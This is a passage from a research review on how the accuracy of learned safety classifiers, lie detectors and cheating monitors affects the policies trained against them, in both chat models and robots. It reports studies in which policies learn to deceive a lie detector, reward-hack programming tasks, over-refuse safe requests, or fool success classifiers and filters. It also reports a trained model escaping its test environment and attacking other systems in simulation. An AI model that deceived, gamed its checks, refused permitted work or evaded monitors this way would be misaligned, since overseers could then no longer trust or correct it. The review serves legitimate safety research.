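Accuracy is also a poorer guide than the catch rate to how honest the trained policy will be. The detector's first and third settings in the table above are 84% and 87% accurate, but the first misses 32% of lies and the third almost none. Cundy and Gleave varied the catch rate by moving one detector's cut-off, so their main results don't show whether training against two different detectors with the same accuracy would produce equally honest policies.

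They also tried a cheaper version in which nobody reviews the flagged replies, so a truthful reply that the detector flags gets −1. With 60,000 lies, a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. Policies were mostly honest at catch rates of 80–90%. Above 90%, where false alarms become common, deception increased again, although the results were preliminary and one run accounted for much of the rise. When false alarms enter the labels, the most sensitive detector is no longer necessarily the best one to train with.

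### Safe RLHF

In a 2023 experiment, Dai and colleagues used a cost model trained on human judgements of harm as the safety classifier. They ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. The model gave harmful replies to 53.1% of the evaluation prompts before this training and 2.5% after the third round. Crowdworkers judged the replies, so these figures did not depend on the cost model's own scores.

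The cost model's accuracy at telling safe replies from harmful ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and was 85.9% in the third, even though the process made the policy much safer. The test data probably became harder, because from the second round on researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the current policy, and the policy itself produced fewer obvious violations. Accuracy figures from different rounds don't measure performance on the same task, and a developer who saw only the drop might have concluded that the classifier was getting worse.

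The labels also made accuracy less informative, because crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. They agreed even less when giving a single overall preference, which is one reason Dai and colleagues collected safety and helpfulness judgements separately.

Dai and colleagues trained their cost model both to separate safe from harmful replies and to rank replies by harmfulness. When they replaced it with the raw score of an ordinary safety classifier, the policy's harmlessness improved much less.

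### Guard models as rewards

Guard models are classifiers that developers release for filtering chatbot traffic. They are cheap to run and easy to obtain, which makes them attractive as training signals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two policies trained with one such classifier, whose F1 score averaged about 84 on seven sets of labelled replies. One had the safety-only reward and the other the hybrid reward. The two outside judges gave these results for Qwen3-4B when it answers without a reasoning step:

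| Reward | Violations according to Qwen3-235B | Violations according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and fewer refusals | 13.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

The classifier was equally accurate in both runs, but one policy produced 45 times as many violations as the other, as judged by Qwen3-235B. The difference came from the rest of the reward, which determined whether an unsafe answer that passed the classifier would receive a higher total reward than a refusal.

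A perfect classifier would also reward blanket refusal, so training against one could well have produced a similar safety-only policy. The second policy is more useful, and its violation rate still fell by about three-quarters, as measured by the stricter judge.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of runs in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, using Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus the probability that the reply was a refusal.

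On the human-labelled replies in WildGuardTest, Jev had an F1 score of 76.8. At the 93% confidence threshold Lee and colleagues set, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and flagged no harmless ones. For comparison, they trained Llama with WildGuard, whose F1 was 76.3. With thresholds that made both classifiers confident equally often, WildGuard confidently passed 33 harmful replies.

The table gives the final results of two runs for each reward. The harm column shows the share of 300 harmful requests that the policy fulfilled. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard test, and its own classifier judged the responses. The refusal column shows refusals on 1,319 borderline prompts that a model should answer.

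| Policy and reward | Harmful requests fulfilled | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | 17.9% |
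| Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

All of these policies ended up safer on this test than they started, even though the classifiers missed a good share of harmful replies. But a developer could not have predicted from Jev's held-out score whether to expect 1.7% or 16.7%. The two Llama runs that used Jev's probability differed almost fourfold, although only the random seed had changed.

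Results also varied between checkpoints of the same run. The Llama run that finished at 15.3% had been at 3.3% after 100 steps and 1.3% after 200. In another run, which used verdicts from the language model GPT-4o mini, the policy fulfilled 73.0% of harmful requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. A developer who evaluated only one checkpoint could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

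### Same accuracy, different policies

Jev and WildGuard had nearly the same F1 score and a similar number of confident misses, so these runs allow a comparison between classifiers that the lie-detector experiment did not. On HarmBench, the policies trained against WildGuard were at least as safe as those trained against Jev. On StrongREJECT, a second test with 313 harmful requests, the WildGuard policies were less safe than both the Jev policies and untrained Llama. StrongREJECT's grader gave untrained Llama's replies an average harmfulness score of 0.018. The score fell to 0.009 and 0.013 in the two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but rose to 0.046 and 0.031 in the two that used WildGuard's. Classifiers with similar held-out scores therefore produced policies that differed in safety on this test, though with only two runs per classifier, the size of the difference is uncertain.

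Comparing Jev's probability with its yes-or-no verdict as rewards is cleaner, because both come from the same classifier. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as an outside judge of the replies written during training. In one Llama run with the probability reward, the share of replies to harmful prompts that it judged harmful fell from 10.3% in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in the second half of training. Between those periods, the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. Because there were fewer harmful replies, the ones Jev confidently passed still fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to harmful prompts.

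Training removed harm faster when Jev could detect it than when it couldn't, so the miss rate rose even though the miss frequency fell and the policy became safer overall. The frequency of confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but the fall was statistically significant in only seven.

When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict, confident misses became more frequent in both runs, rising from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward is less detailed than a probability. For 92% of harmful prompts, all eight replies earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them, compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability. For the remaining prompts, the rewards differed much more than they did with probabilities, so training relied on a few strong signals. These policies still did better on HarmBench than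 untrained Llama, so a developer who looked only at that test would not have noticed the rise in missed harm.

The absolute numbers depend on Qwen3Guard, which was probably too strict. Two people labelled a sample of replies from late in two other Llama runs. Of 60 replies that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". The two people agreed with each other little more often than chance would predict. When the remaining disagreements are about cases like these, neither a classifier's miss rate nor a policy's violation rate can be measured very precisely.

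### Over-refusal as the cost of false alarms

A policy over-refuses when it declines requests that it could safely answer. False alarms encourage this because they make a safe answer risky for the policy. Suppose a full answer earns h more points than a refusal, and that a classifier flags it by mistake with probability f, at a penalty of λ points. Refusing then earns more on average whenever

f · λ > h

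Classifier A wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and each flag carries a 10-point penalty, so a safe answer loses 0.2 points on average. The policy therefore gains by refusing only if a full answer would otherwise score less than 0.2 points more than a refusal. If the classifier flags 30% of safe answers on a sensitive topic such as medication, that threshold rises to 3 points. A policy may therefore refuse many safe requests on particular subjects even when the classifier's average false-alarm rate is low.

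*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model of Dai and colleagues had this problem. The paper shows harmless replies that the cost model scored 0.70 and 0.80, where a score above zero means unsafe. It attributes these scores to training on rankings, which requires the model to give one of two harmless replies a higher cost than the other. That doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because both costs could still be below zero, and the training also pushed the costs of harmless replies below zero. The examples were also selected, so they don't show how often false alarms occur. Human raters found the policy from the third round far more helpful than the original Alpaca, so any over-refusal did not outweigh its other improvements.

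Lee and colleagues tested this more directly with a variant in which GPT-4o mini replaced Jev as the judge whenever Jev was less than 93% confident. In the human-labelled sample, GPT-4o mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful replies in this uncertain group but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. On Llama, its false alarms raised refusals of borderline prompts from 25.6% and 15.7% with Jev alone to 49.7% and 39.3%, while the improvement on HarmBench was within the margin of error. On Qwen, refusals did not differ consistently.

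Over-refusal can also have causes other than false alarms. Jev made no confident false alarms in the test on human-labelled replies, but training Qwen on its probabilities raised refusals of borderline prompts from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. Jev's harm score applied only to harmful prompts, and the policy received more reward for answering borderline prompts than for refusing them. The policies probably learned to refuse harmful requests and generalised this to requests that resembled them.

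The safety-only policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is the extreme case of over-refusal. Its test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Penalising refusals largely solved the problem but raised the violation rate.

Adding a reward for helpfulness does not guarantee fewer refusals. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, the reward made the policies' answers to ordinary questions much better, and the Llama policies beat the untrained model in more than half of the comparisons. But both Llama policies refused more borderline prompts than the corresponding policies trained without the reward, so developers have to measure helpfulness and over-refusal separately.

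### Penalties for reward hacking

Some classifiers detect cheating on a task instead of harmful content. They are also safety classifiers, because they judge whether the policy has broken a rule and training penalises the outputs they flag. In programming tasks, researchers usually know whether the policy cheated because they built the loophole.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming, medical advice and short biographies. Each task had a flaw that let the model score well without doing what the researchers intended. They compared real classifiers with simulated ones that gave correct verdicts except for random errors. Simulated classifiers with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

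On the programming task, a cheating solution earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if the classifier flagged it. With a classifier that made random errors and was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned more, at about 1.25 points after penalties for false alarms. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for honesty. A 70% accurate classifier should therefore have been too weak to prevent cheating, but it still did no worse than the real classifiers.

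Held-out performance also didn't reveal the differences between the real classifiers. Wong and colleagues found that several language models performed about equally well as judges on held-out data. But the policy solved 12.7% of programming problems honestly when trained against one judge and 19.4% when trained against a more capable one. On the biography task, a different kind of classifier caught 68% of violations in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the policy's training.

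Better design helped in most cases. Wong and colleagues lowered the classifiers' cut-offs, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. They also used easier problems and, where the classifier was a language model, a stronger model. On medical advice, violations fell by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. On biographies, the same changes cut violations by 86 points with a language-model judge but by only 9 with a classifier that wasn't a language model.

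*hacktrace* (2026) reports a more successful penalty. Without it, 95.9% of the Qwen3-14B programs that passed the visible tests were cheating. With a strong penalty, only 4.0% were, and the share of honest passes reached 37.6%. The classifier also remained accurate on the policy's own outputs, ranking a cheating attempt above an honest one 99.3% of the time. Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating, as one would expect if they reduced the policy's reward by less than cheating increased it.

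In a longer experiment with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the same kind of classifier eliminated cheating, while another classifier trained on the same labels left it at 50.9%. When the penalty was halved, the second classifier led to less cheating than the first.

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a perfectly safe policy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) based its penalty on each output's true status instead of a learned classifier's verdict. Increasing the penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on two other programming benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. A policy can still break the rule in situations its training did not cover, so some violations that remain after training are not caused by classifier error.

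Developers of the largest models have published less about results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for cheating and other defects in the company's training tasks. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix and put them back only after fixing them. In some cases, staff had wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Such a process misses both the flaws that monitors fail to detect and those that reviewers wrongly dismiss, so its overall miss rate can be much higher than the monitors' own.

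To see what such misses could lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the production models tested behaved as badly. Anthropic has since added a classifier to its higher-risk training tasks to detect attempts to escape the test environment, and modified it to avoid rewarding the policy for evading detection. The post includes neither the classifier's accuracy nor the violation rate of the policies trained with it.

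## What happens when robots and simulated agents are trained under learned constraints?

A simulator records exactly when a car leaves its lane or a robot breaks its speed limit, so researchers can check the classifier's labels and the policy's behaviour against that record. Few have checked both. In the most detailed check, Keswani and colleagues found that their classifier missed up to a quarter of unsafe steps, although the policies trained with it met the safety limit on every task.

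### Labelling the present or predicting what follows

The simplest classifier for a control task labels the present state, for example whether a car is touching an obstacle. This label is easy to check but often comes too late. A car heading for a wall two metres away at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash.

A hazard critic instead predicts whether a violation will follow. Its definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let h be positive in states that break the constraint and negative in all others. The hazard of a state s is then

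V(s) = min over policies of (max over present and future steps of h)

The maximum is for the worst moment on the way, and the minimum is for the best possible driving. A state is *feasible* if V(s) ≤ 0, meaning at least one policy can avoid violations from there on. From an infeasible state, every policy eventually breaks the constraint, even if the state is safe for now, as it is for the car two metres from the wall. The hazard of an action, Q(s, a), is defined like V(s) but with the first action fixed.

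A hazard critic's measured accuracy can change when only the policy changes, if an evaluator labels each moment by what happened afterwards. Suppose a car is 100 metres from a wall, with room to brake. A policy that brakes will avoid the wall, but real policies don't always drive as well as possible, and one that accelerates will crash. The evaluator will label the earlier moment safe under the first policy and unsafe under the second, even though the state and action at that moment were identical.

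### Learning a hazard critic from recordings

Keswani and colleagues trained their critic and policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, because letting a robot learn by trial and error would cause the accidents that the training is meant to prevent. They set h to 25 for recorded states that broke the constraint and −1 for the rest. The critic then learns by working backwards from each recorded step to the one before it:

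Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V(s′))

Here s′ is the next state, and γ = 0.99 slightly discounts the future. An action's hazard is thus roughly the larger of the present violation and the hazard of the next state.

In principle, V(s′) is the lowest hazard among all possible next actions. But the recordings contain only some of those actions, and the critic may badly underestimate the hazard of the others. The method therefore estimates a low hazard value among the recorded actions only. It also trains two critics and uses the higher estimate.

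The critic then determines what the policy learns from each recorded step. If it rates both the state and the action as feasible, training pushes the policy towards higher predicted reward. If it rates both as infeasible, training pushes the policy towards lower hazard. Training skips steps where the two ratings disagree. On all other steps, a further term pulls the policy towards the recorded action. Keswani and colleagues prove that this term keeps the target action used in training within λL/2 of the recorded one, where λ is the weight on the critic's estimate and L is the steepest slope of that estimate. The bound does not cover the actions the policy takes once it is running.

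At run time, the critic filters the policy's 16 proposed actions. It also makes them less varied near the predicted boundary of the feasible region, where the policy samples only its more typical actions.

The policies met the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks, which range from walking robots and drones to highway driving. The limit allows an average cost of 5 or 10 points per episode, depending on the task, and the average was zero on only 10 tasks. Each average covers three training runs. On one car task, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because the average was 0.65 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.10.

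### The critic's errors on the policy's own steps

The critic's error rates on the swimming and drone tasks, given earlier, come from an audit of five tasks in which Keswani and colleagues labelled each step by whether a violation occurred then or later in the episode. The share of unsafe steps and the accuracy in this table follow from the error rates and the precision they report:

| Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe steps | Accuracy | Average cost / limit |
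|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | undefined | 9.2% | 0% | 91% | 0.00 |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | undefined | 20.3% | 0% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Drone, straight run | 25.7% | 32.4% | 13% | 69% | 0.58 |
| Car, circle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 16% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 26% | 71% | 0.76 |

These are poor scores. On all five tasks, a classifier that passed every step would have been more accurate than the critic.

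The miss rate is undefined for the two speed-limit tasks because the policies committed no violations there, so the denominator is zero. Twenty thousand steps without a violation are good evidence about the policy, but they don't show whether the critic would recognise a violation. To measure a miss rate, a developer would need violations from another source, such as the recordings or a deliberately reckless policy. The critic might do better or worse on those than on violations committed by the policy trained against it.

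### How a poor critic can accompany a compliant policy

Part of the explanation is that a single violation near the end of an episode leads the audit to label every earlier step in that episode unsafe. The drone audit covered 4,000 steps, which would be 20 episodes of 200 steps if it followed the benchmark's usual procedure. Its roughly 540 unsafe steps could then come from as few as three episodes. Violations were much rarer than unsafe steps, with an average cost of about 2.9 points per episode against a limit of 5, but at least three flights in 20 would still have included one.

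Some of the misses may also not be critic errors, because the critic estimates whether a violation is avoidable, while the audit records whether the policy avoided it. If the critic passes an action that leaves plenty of room to brake and the policy later fails to brake, the audit counts a miss.

The average cost for the car task is zero in the main results, but in the audit, violations followed about 16% of the car's steps. The two figures probably come from different policies or episodes, so the audit is weaker evidence for the car than for the drone and the four-legged robot.

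The rest of the training method also matters. Keswani and colleagues changed only how the policy learned from the critics, replacing the original method with a common one that imitates recorded actions and gives exponentially more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. On two tasks, the policy's cost then exceeded the limit at several points during training, while the original method stayed below it. In another test, they kept the 16 proposals but fixed how varied they were. On a car navigation task, the cost rose from 0.80 times the limit to between 1.36 and 1.63 times. The critics were the same in each comparison, so a developer could not have used their error rates to predict which version would be safe.

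Staying near the recorded actions limits how far the policy can exploit the critic, but it doesn't make the policy safe, because the recordings contain many violations. Policies that simply imitated all the recordings had average costs of 3 to 11 times the limit, depending on the group of tasks. The critic had to be good enough to steer the policy towards the safer recorded behaviour.

Choosing among several proposals contributed less than one might expect. On five tasks, none of them among the three with measured miss rates, policies met the cost limit even with a single proposal. Increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 16 reduced the cost on a hopping task from 0.40 times the limit to zero. Increasing it to 64 did not raise the cost on any of the five tasks, although best-of-n selection can cause a steep rise in violations. This is probably because all 64 proposals resembled the recorded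 actions on which the critic had been trained, so there were few unusual errors for selection to find.

### Wrong constraints and near-expert policies

An older experiment separated the accuracy of a constraint from the quality of the policy even more sharply. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that infer an unstated rule from an expert's behaviour. For example, if expert drivers never take a shortcut through an area, the area is probably forbidden. The methods alternate between updating a learned constraint and training a policy that obeys it.

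On 7-by-7 grid maps, the learned constraints differed clearly from the true ones, usually by forbidding too many squares. Yet three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's. One of the three used an ordinary binary classifier as its constraint, trained to tell expert behaviour from the policy's own.

The policy is trained on a known reward, so the learned constraint only needs to rule out the forbidden squares that the policy would otherwise cross to earn more reward. A false alarm on a square that no good route crosses doesn't change the policy, but it lowers the classifier's accuracy as much as an error on the best shortcut.

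The same methods did much worse on simulated robots, where each constraint was a single boundary on the robot's position. The table gives the share of test runs in which the policy crossed the true boundary:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| Classifier penalty added to the reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
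| Maximum-entropy inference | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| Distribution over possible constraints | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

In the pendulum task, a small error in the learned boundary can matter a lot because the best legal position is only 0.005 from the forbidden region. The agent balances a pole on a cart and receives ten times as much reward per step at position −0.01 as at 0, and the forbidden region begins at −0.015. If the learned boundary is slightly too far to the left, the policy violates the real one.

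Policies that violate a constraint less often can still fail in other ways. In a highway simulator built from recordings of German traffic, policies trained with the classifier's penalty added to the reward broke a minimum-distance rule in 19% of runs, compared with 31–41% for the other methods. But these policies drove off the road much more often.

The grid maps are good evidence that an inaccurate constraint can still produce a safe policy, but the robot results suggest that relying on this is risky. Liu and colleagues compared the grid constraints visually, without miss or false-alarm rates, so their results can't show how inaccurate a constraint can be before the policy becomes unsafe.

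### Learning a cost function from few violations

Real recordings often contain hardly any violations, because people intervene before the robot hits something. These recordings end in states that look safe but would have led to a collision within a few steps. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PROCO.

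PROCO first gives a language model a written description of the safety rule and asks it to write a cost function, a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. It tells the model to make the function stricter than the rule. The method then tests the function on up to 100 recorded violations and requests a new version unless the function catches all of them. The share of safe states that the function flags must also fall within a chosen range, so some false alarms are intended.

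With so small a sample, even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of about 3%.

A learned model of the robot's motion simulates futures from recorded starting points, and the accepted cost function labels them. These futures supply the missing violations, and a hazard critic learns from them. The cost function's strictness helps because errors in the motion model grow with each simulated step. If the function already flags states close to a collision, the simulation needs fewer steps to get from a state where a collision is unavoidable to a flagged one, so it accumulates less error.

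Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the recordings for 17 robot tasks and trained policies with three existing methods, with and without PROCO:

| Training method | Tasks within the limit, without PROCO | With PROCO | Average cost / limit, without PROCO | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 | 1.44 |

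The method produced cost functions in the same way for all three rows, but the number of tasks within the limit ranged from 8 to 15. The extra safety also came with a drop in normalised reward, from 0.50 to 0.14 with FISOR.

The policies became less safe when the instructions no longer included a request for a stricter function. The stricter function was therefore better for training, even though it raised more false alarms and so may have been less accurate.

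Xue and colleagues also compared the hazard critic with a reference critic that had been trained on many more violations. They found that the hazard critic almost never rated a state as safe when the reference critic rated it as unsafe. Because the reference critic was also learned, this result measures agreement between two classifiers, not the hazard critic's miss rate.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost model from whole trajectories instead of labelled states. The training data are a large set of trajectories of unknown safety and 50 known to be unsafe. The model learns to give the unsafe trajectories a higher total cost than the others, and the policy then imitates the large set while avoiding actions with high predicted long-term cost.

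They directly tested whether a better cost model leads to a better policy. On six tasks, they compared each recording's learned and true costs, then trained a second policy using the true cost and compared it with the policy trained using the learned cost.

| Task | Does the learned cost match the true cost? | Policy trained on the learned cost, compared with the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | Yes | Nearly identical |
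| Ant, speed limit | Yes | Nearly identical |
| Swimmer, speed limit | Partly | Nearly identical |
| Circling inside boundaries | Yes | Worse |
| Reaching goals | Partly | Low cost, but less reward |
| Pressing buttons | Partly | Low cost, but less reward |

A more accurate cost model did not always produce a better policy. The swimmer's cost model was only partly right, but its policy did about as well as one trained on the true cost. On the circling task, the model recovered the true cost, but its policy did worse than one trained on the true cost. One possible reason is that Burnwal and colleagues compared total costs over whole recordings. A model can get the total right while assigning costs to the wrong steps, and the policy learns from the cost of each step.

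Of these four studies, only the one by Keswani and colleagues reports miss and false-alarm rates, measured against actual outcomes, alongside the trained policy's true cost. Both error rates are available for only 3 of its 26 tasks. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers in the wider field report both kinds of result.

### Safety filters inside world models

Robots that work from camera images usually have no list of exact positions and speeds for a hazard critic to use. Many instead rely on a world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and makes its predictions in that form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that a world model's predictive accuracy is not enough to establish its safety, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

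*Latent safety filters* combine the two kinds of classifier described above. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a failure classifier labels latent states as safe or failed. A hazard critic then trains on futures simulated in the world model to predict which states lead to failure. If the critic rates an action as too hazardous while the robot is working, the filter replaces it with one from a backup policy trained for safety.

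The filter can fail even when the failure classifier is right about every state, because the critic depends on the world model's predictions. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery zone where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing filters intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle. Testing on a held-out set of ordinary drives would not have revealed this problem, since none of them included the slippery zone.

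One of the filters that failed was designed for unfamiliar situations. It used the approach of *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which trains several predictors and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree about it. In the slippery zone, the predictors agreed but were all wrong.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image. When recent predictions have been far off, their filter evaluates the action against the worst of a wider range of possible next states. In the car example, this triggered the backup policy in time. They also report that their filter had significantly fewer failures than the existing filters, both in simulation and on a real robot. Their mathematical guarantee covers how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers, not how often the robot fails.

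A world model can also discard information that the classifier needs. It learns to predict future latent states, and it may do that well without representing a small obstacle. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, every filter that uses that state must treat them alike, and training the classifier further can't fix this. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) therefore trains the world model and the failure classifier together, so that the classifier's errors also change what the latent state retains.

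Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the effect of this loss of information. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe steps are in these mixed cells, the overlap is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can then catch every recorded violation only by flagging every mixed cell as unsafe, which gives it a false-alarm rate of at least 20%. The filters they deploy can make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare latent states but does not directly limit how well those filters perform.

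*Conformal calibration* sets each filter's threshold, using held-out violations to control the miss rate. With 99 held-out violations and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest hazard score among them, and the filter rejects any action that scores at least that high. A new violation then has at most a 5% chance of passing, averaged over possible calibration sets. This holds even for a badly trained classifier, though a filter built on one will usually reject many more safe actions.

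The experiment compared three designs on a task in which a robot had to steer a ball past a block that it could see only through its camera. One design added a classifier to a finished world model, another used the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone. At the same calibrated level, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

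The calibration guarantee holds only if the violations encountered in use resemble those used to set the filter's threshold. Mootz and colleagues kept the planner fixed, which makes this condition easier to meet. A policy trained to get its actions past the filter would learn to propose violations with unusually low hazard scores, and the 5% limit would no longer apply to them.

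## Does retraining the classifier during policy learning keep it reliable?

When a classifier becomes less reliable as the policy changes, researchers can keep retraining it on the policy's new outputs. In most of the experiments below, this produced better policies than training the classifier only once. But the new outputs need labels, and cheap labeling methods introduce errors. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Keep or Roll Back?* that the average miss rate of a classifier trained on its own labels rose from 5% to a peak of 32%.

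### Comparing the policy with an expert

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that requires no labelling. Like the constraint-inference methods described earlier, it infers an unstated rule from recordings of an expert who obeys it. It also needs a known reward and a simulator, though the simulator does not have to contain the rule.

Their classifier, ζ, gives every combination of state and action a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Training repeats four steps:

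1. Train the policy to maximise reward while keeping its average cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small limit.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Adjust the classifier so that it rates the expert's steps as more allowed and the policy's steps as less allowed.
4. Return to step 1.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient

(average of ∇ log ζ over expert trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over policy trajectories)

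The two terms cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike, and the second term lowers ζ where only the policy goes. The classifier therefore stops changing once the policy matches the expert.

This gradient comes from a model of a constrained agent in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward) × ζ, so high-reward trajectories are common unless the constraint forbids them. Training makes the expert's recordings more likely by raising their ζ or lowering the total of this product over all possible trajectories. The policy term is the gradient of the logarithm of that total. A further term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the classifier forbids as little as possible.

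Training a new policy for every small change in the classifier would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the classifier several times on the same trajectories and weight each step by ζ_new / ζ_old. If an update lowers a step's ζ from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.25, because a policy that obeyed the new classifier would take that step about a quarter as often.

The weights become unreliable as the classifier changes, so training stops and returns to step 1 when the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies is too large. Under the model, the divergence of the old policy from the new one is log(mean weight) − mean(log weight), where a trajectory's weight is the product of its steps' weights. The paper instead uses 2 log(mean weight) as an upper bound, which can't be right in general because it is negative whenever the mean weight is below 1. Even so, removing either the weights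 or the stopping rule worsened results on a simulated running robot.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a gold tile on a track, and it can cheat by moving back and forth over a single tile. In the other two, moving backwards is easier for the simulated robots, but it takes them into a region that the true constraint forbids.

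They compared it with two simpler classifiers. They trained the first only once, to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained policy. Policies trained against it did much worse, probably because it had no examples of what a policy does after the most obvious shortcut is closed. They trained the second alongside the policy, as an adversary, to tell the policy from the expert, and added log ζ to the reward. Policies trained against it matched the expert, as did those trained with the main method.

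The two methods that retrained the classifier looked equally good until the researchers reused the constraints learned on a four-legged robot. They used them to train a simple point robot with a different reward and the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the main method's constraint gave expert-level results. Agents trained with the adversarial method's constraint committed no violations but got less reward than agents trained with no constraint, because that constraint was too restrictive.

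Retraining a classifier until its own policy behaves well therefore doesn't ensure a low false-alarm rate, because false alarms can occur in places that policy has no reason to go, as on the grid maps described earlier. Alternating between training the classifier and training the policy doesn't guarantee safety either. In the constraint-inference benchmark by Liu and colleagues, some alternating methods still produced policies that crossed the true boundary in most runs.

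### Treating everything the policy does as wrong

Robot researchers often train classifiers to recognise success instead of safety. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the task being complete. Here a miss is a failed attempt that the classifier labels a success, and a false alarm is a success that it labels a failure.

A policy trained against a fixed success classifier can learn to produce camera images that the classifier mistakes for success. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, includes a method called VICE that deals with this automatically. The user supplies only examples of success. VICE adds every state the policy visits to the training set as an example of failure and updates the classifier after each iteration. An image that fools the classifier therefore soon becomes a negative example and stops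 receiving a high reward.

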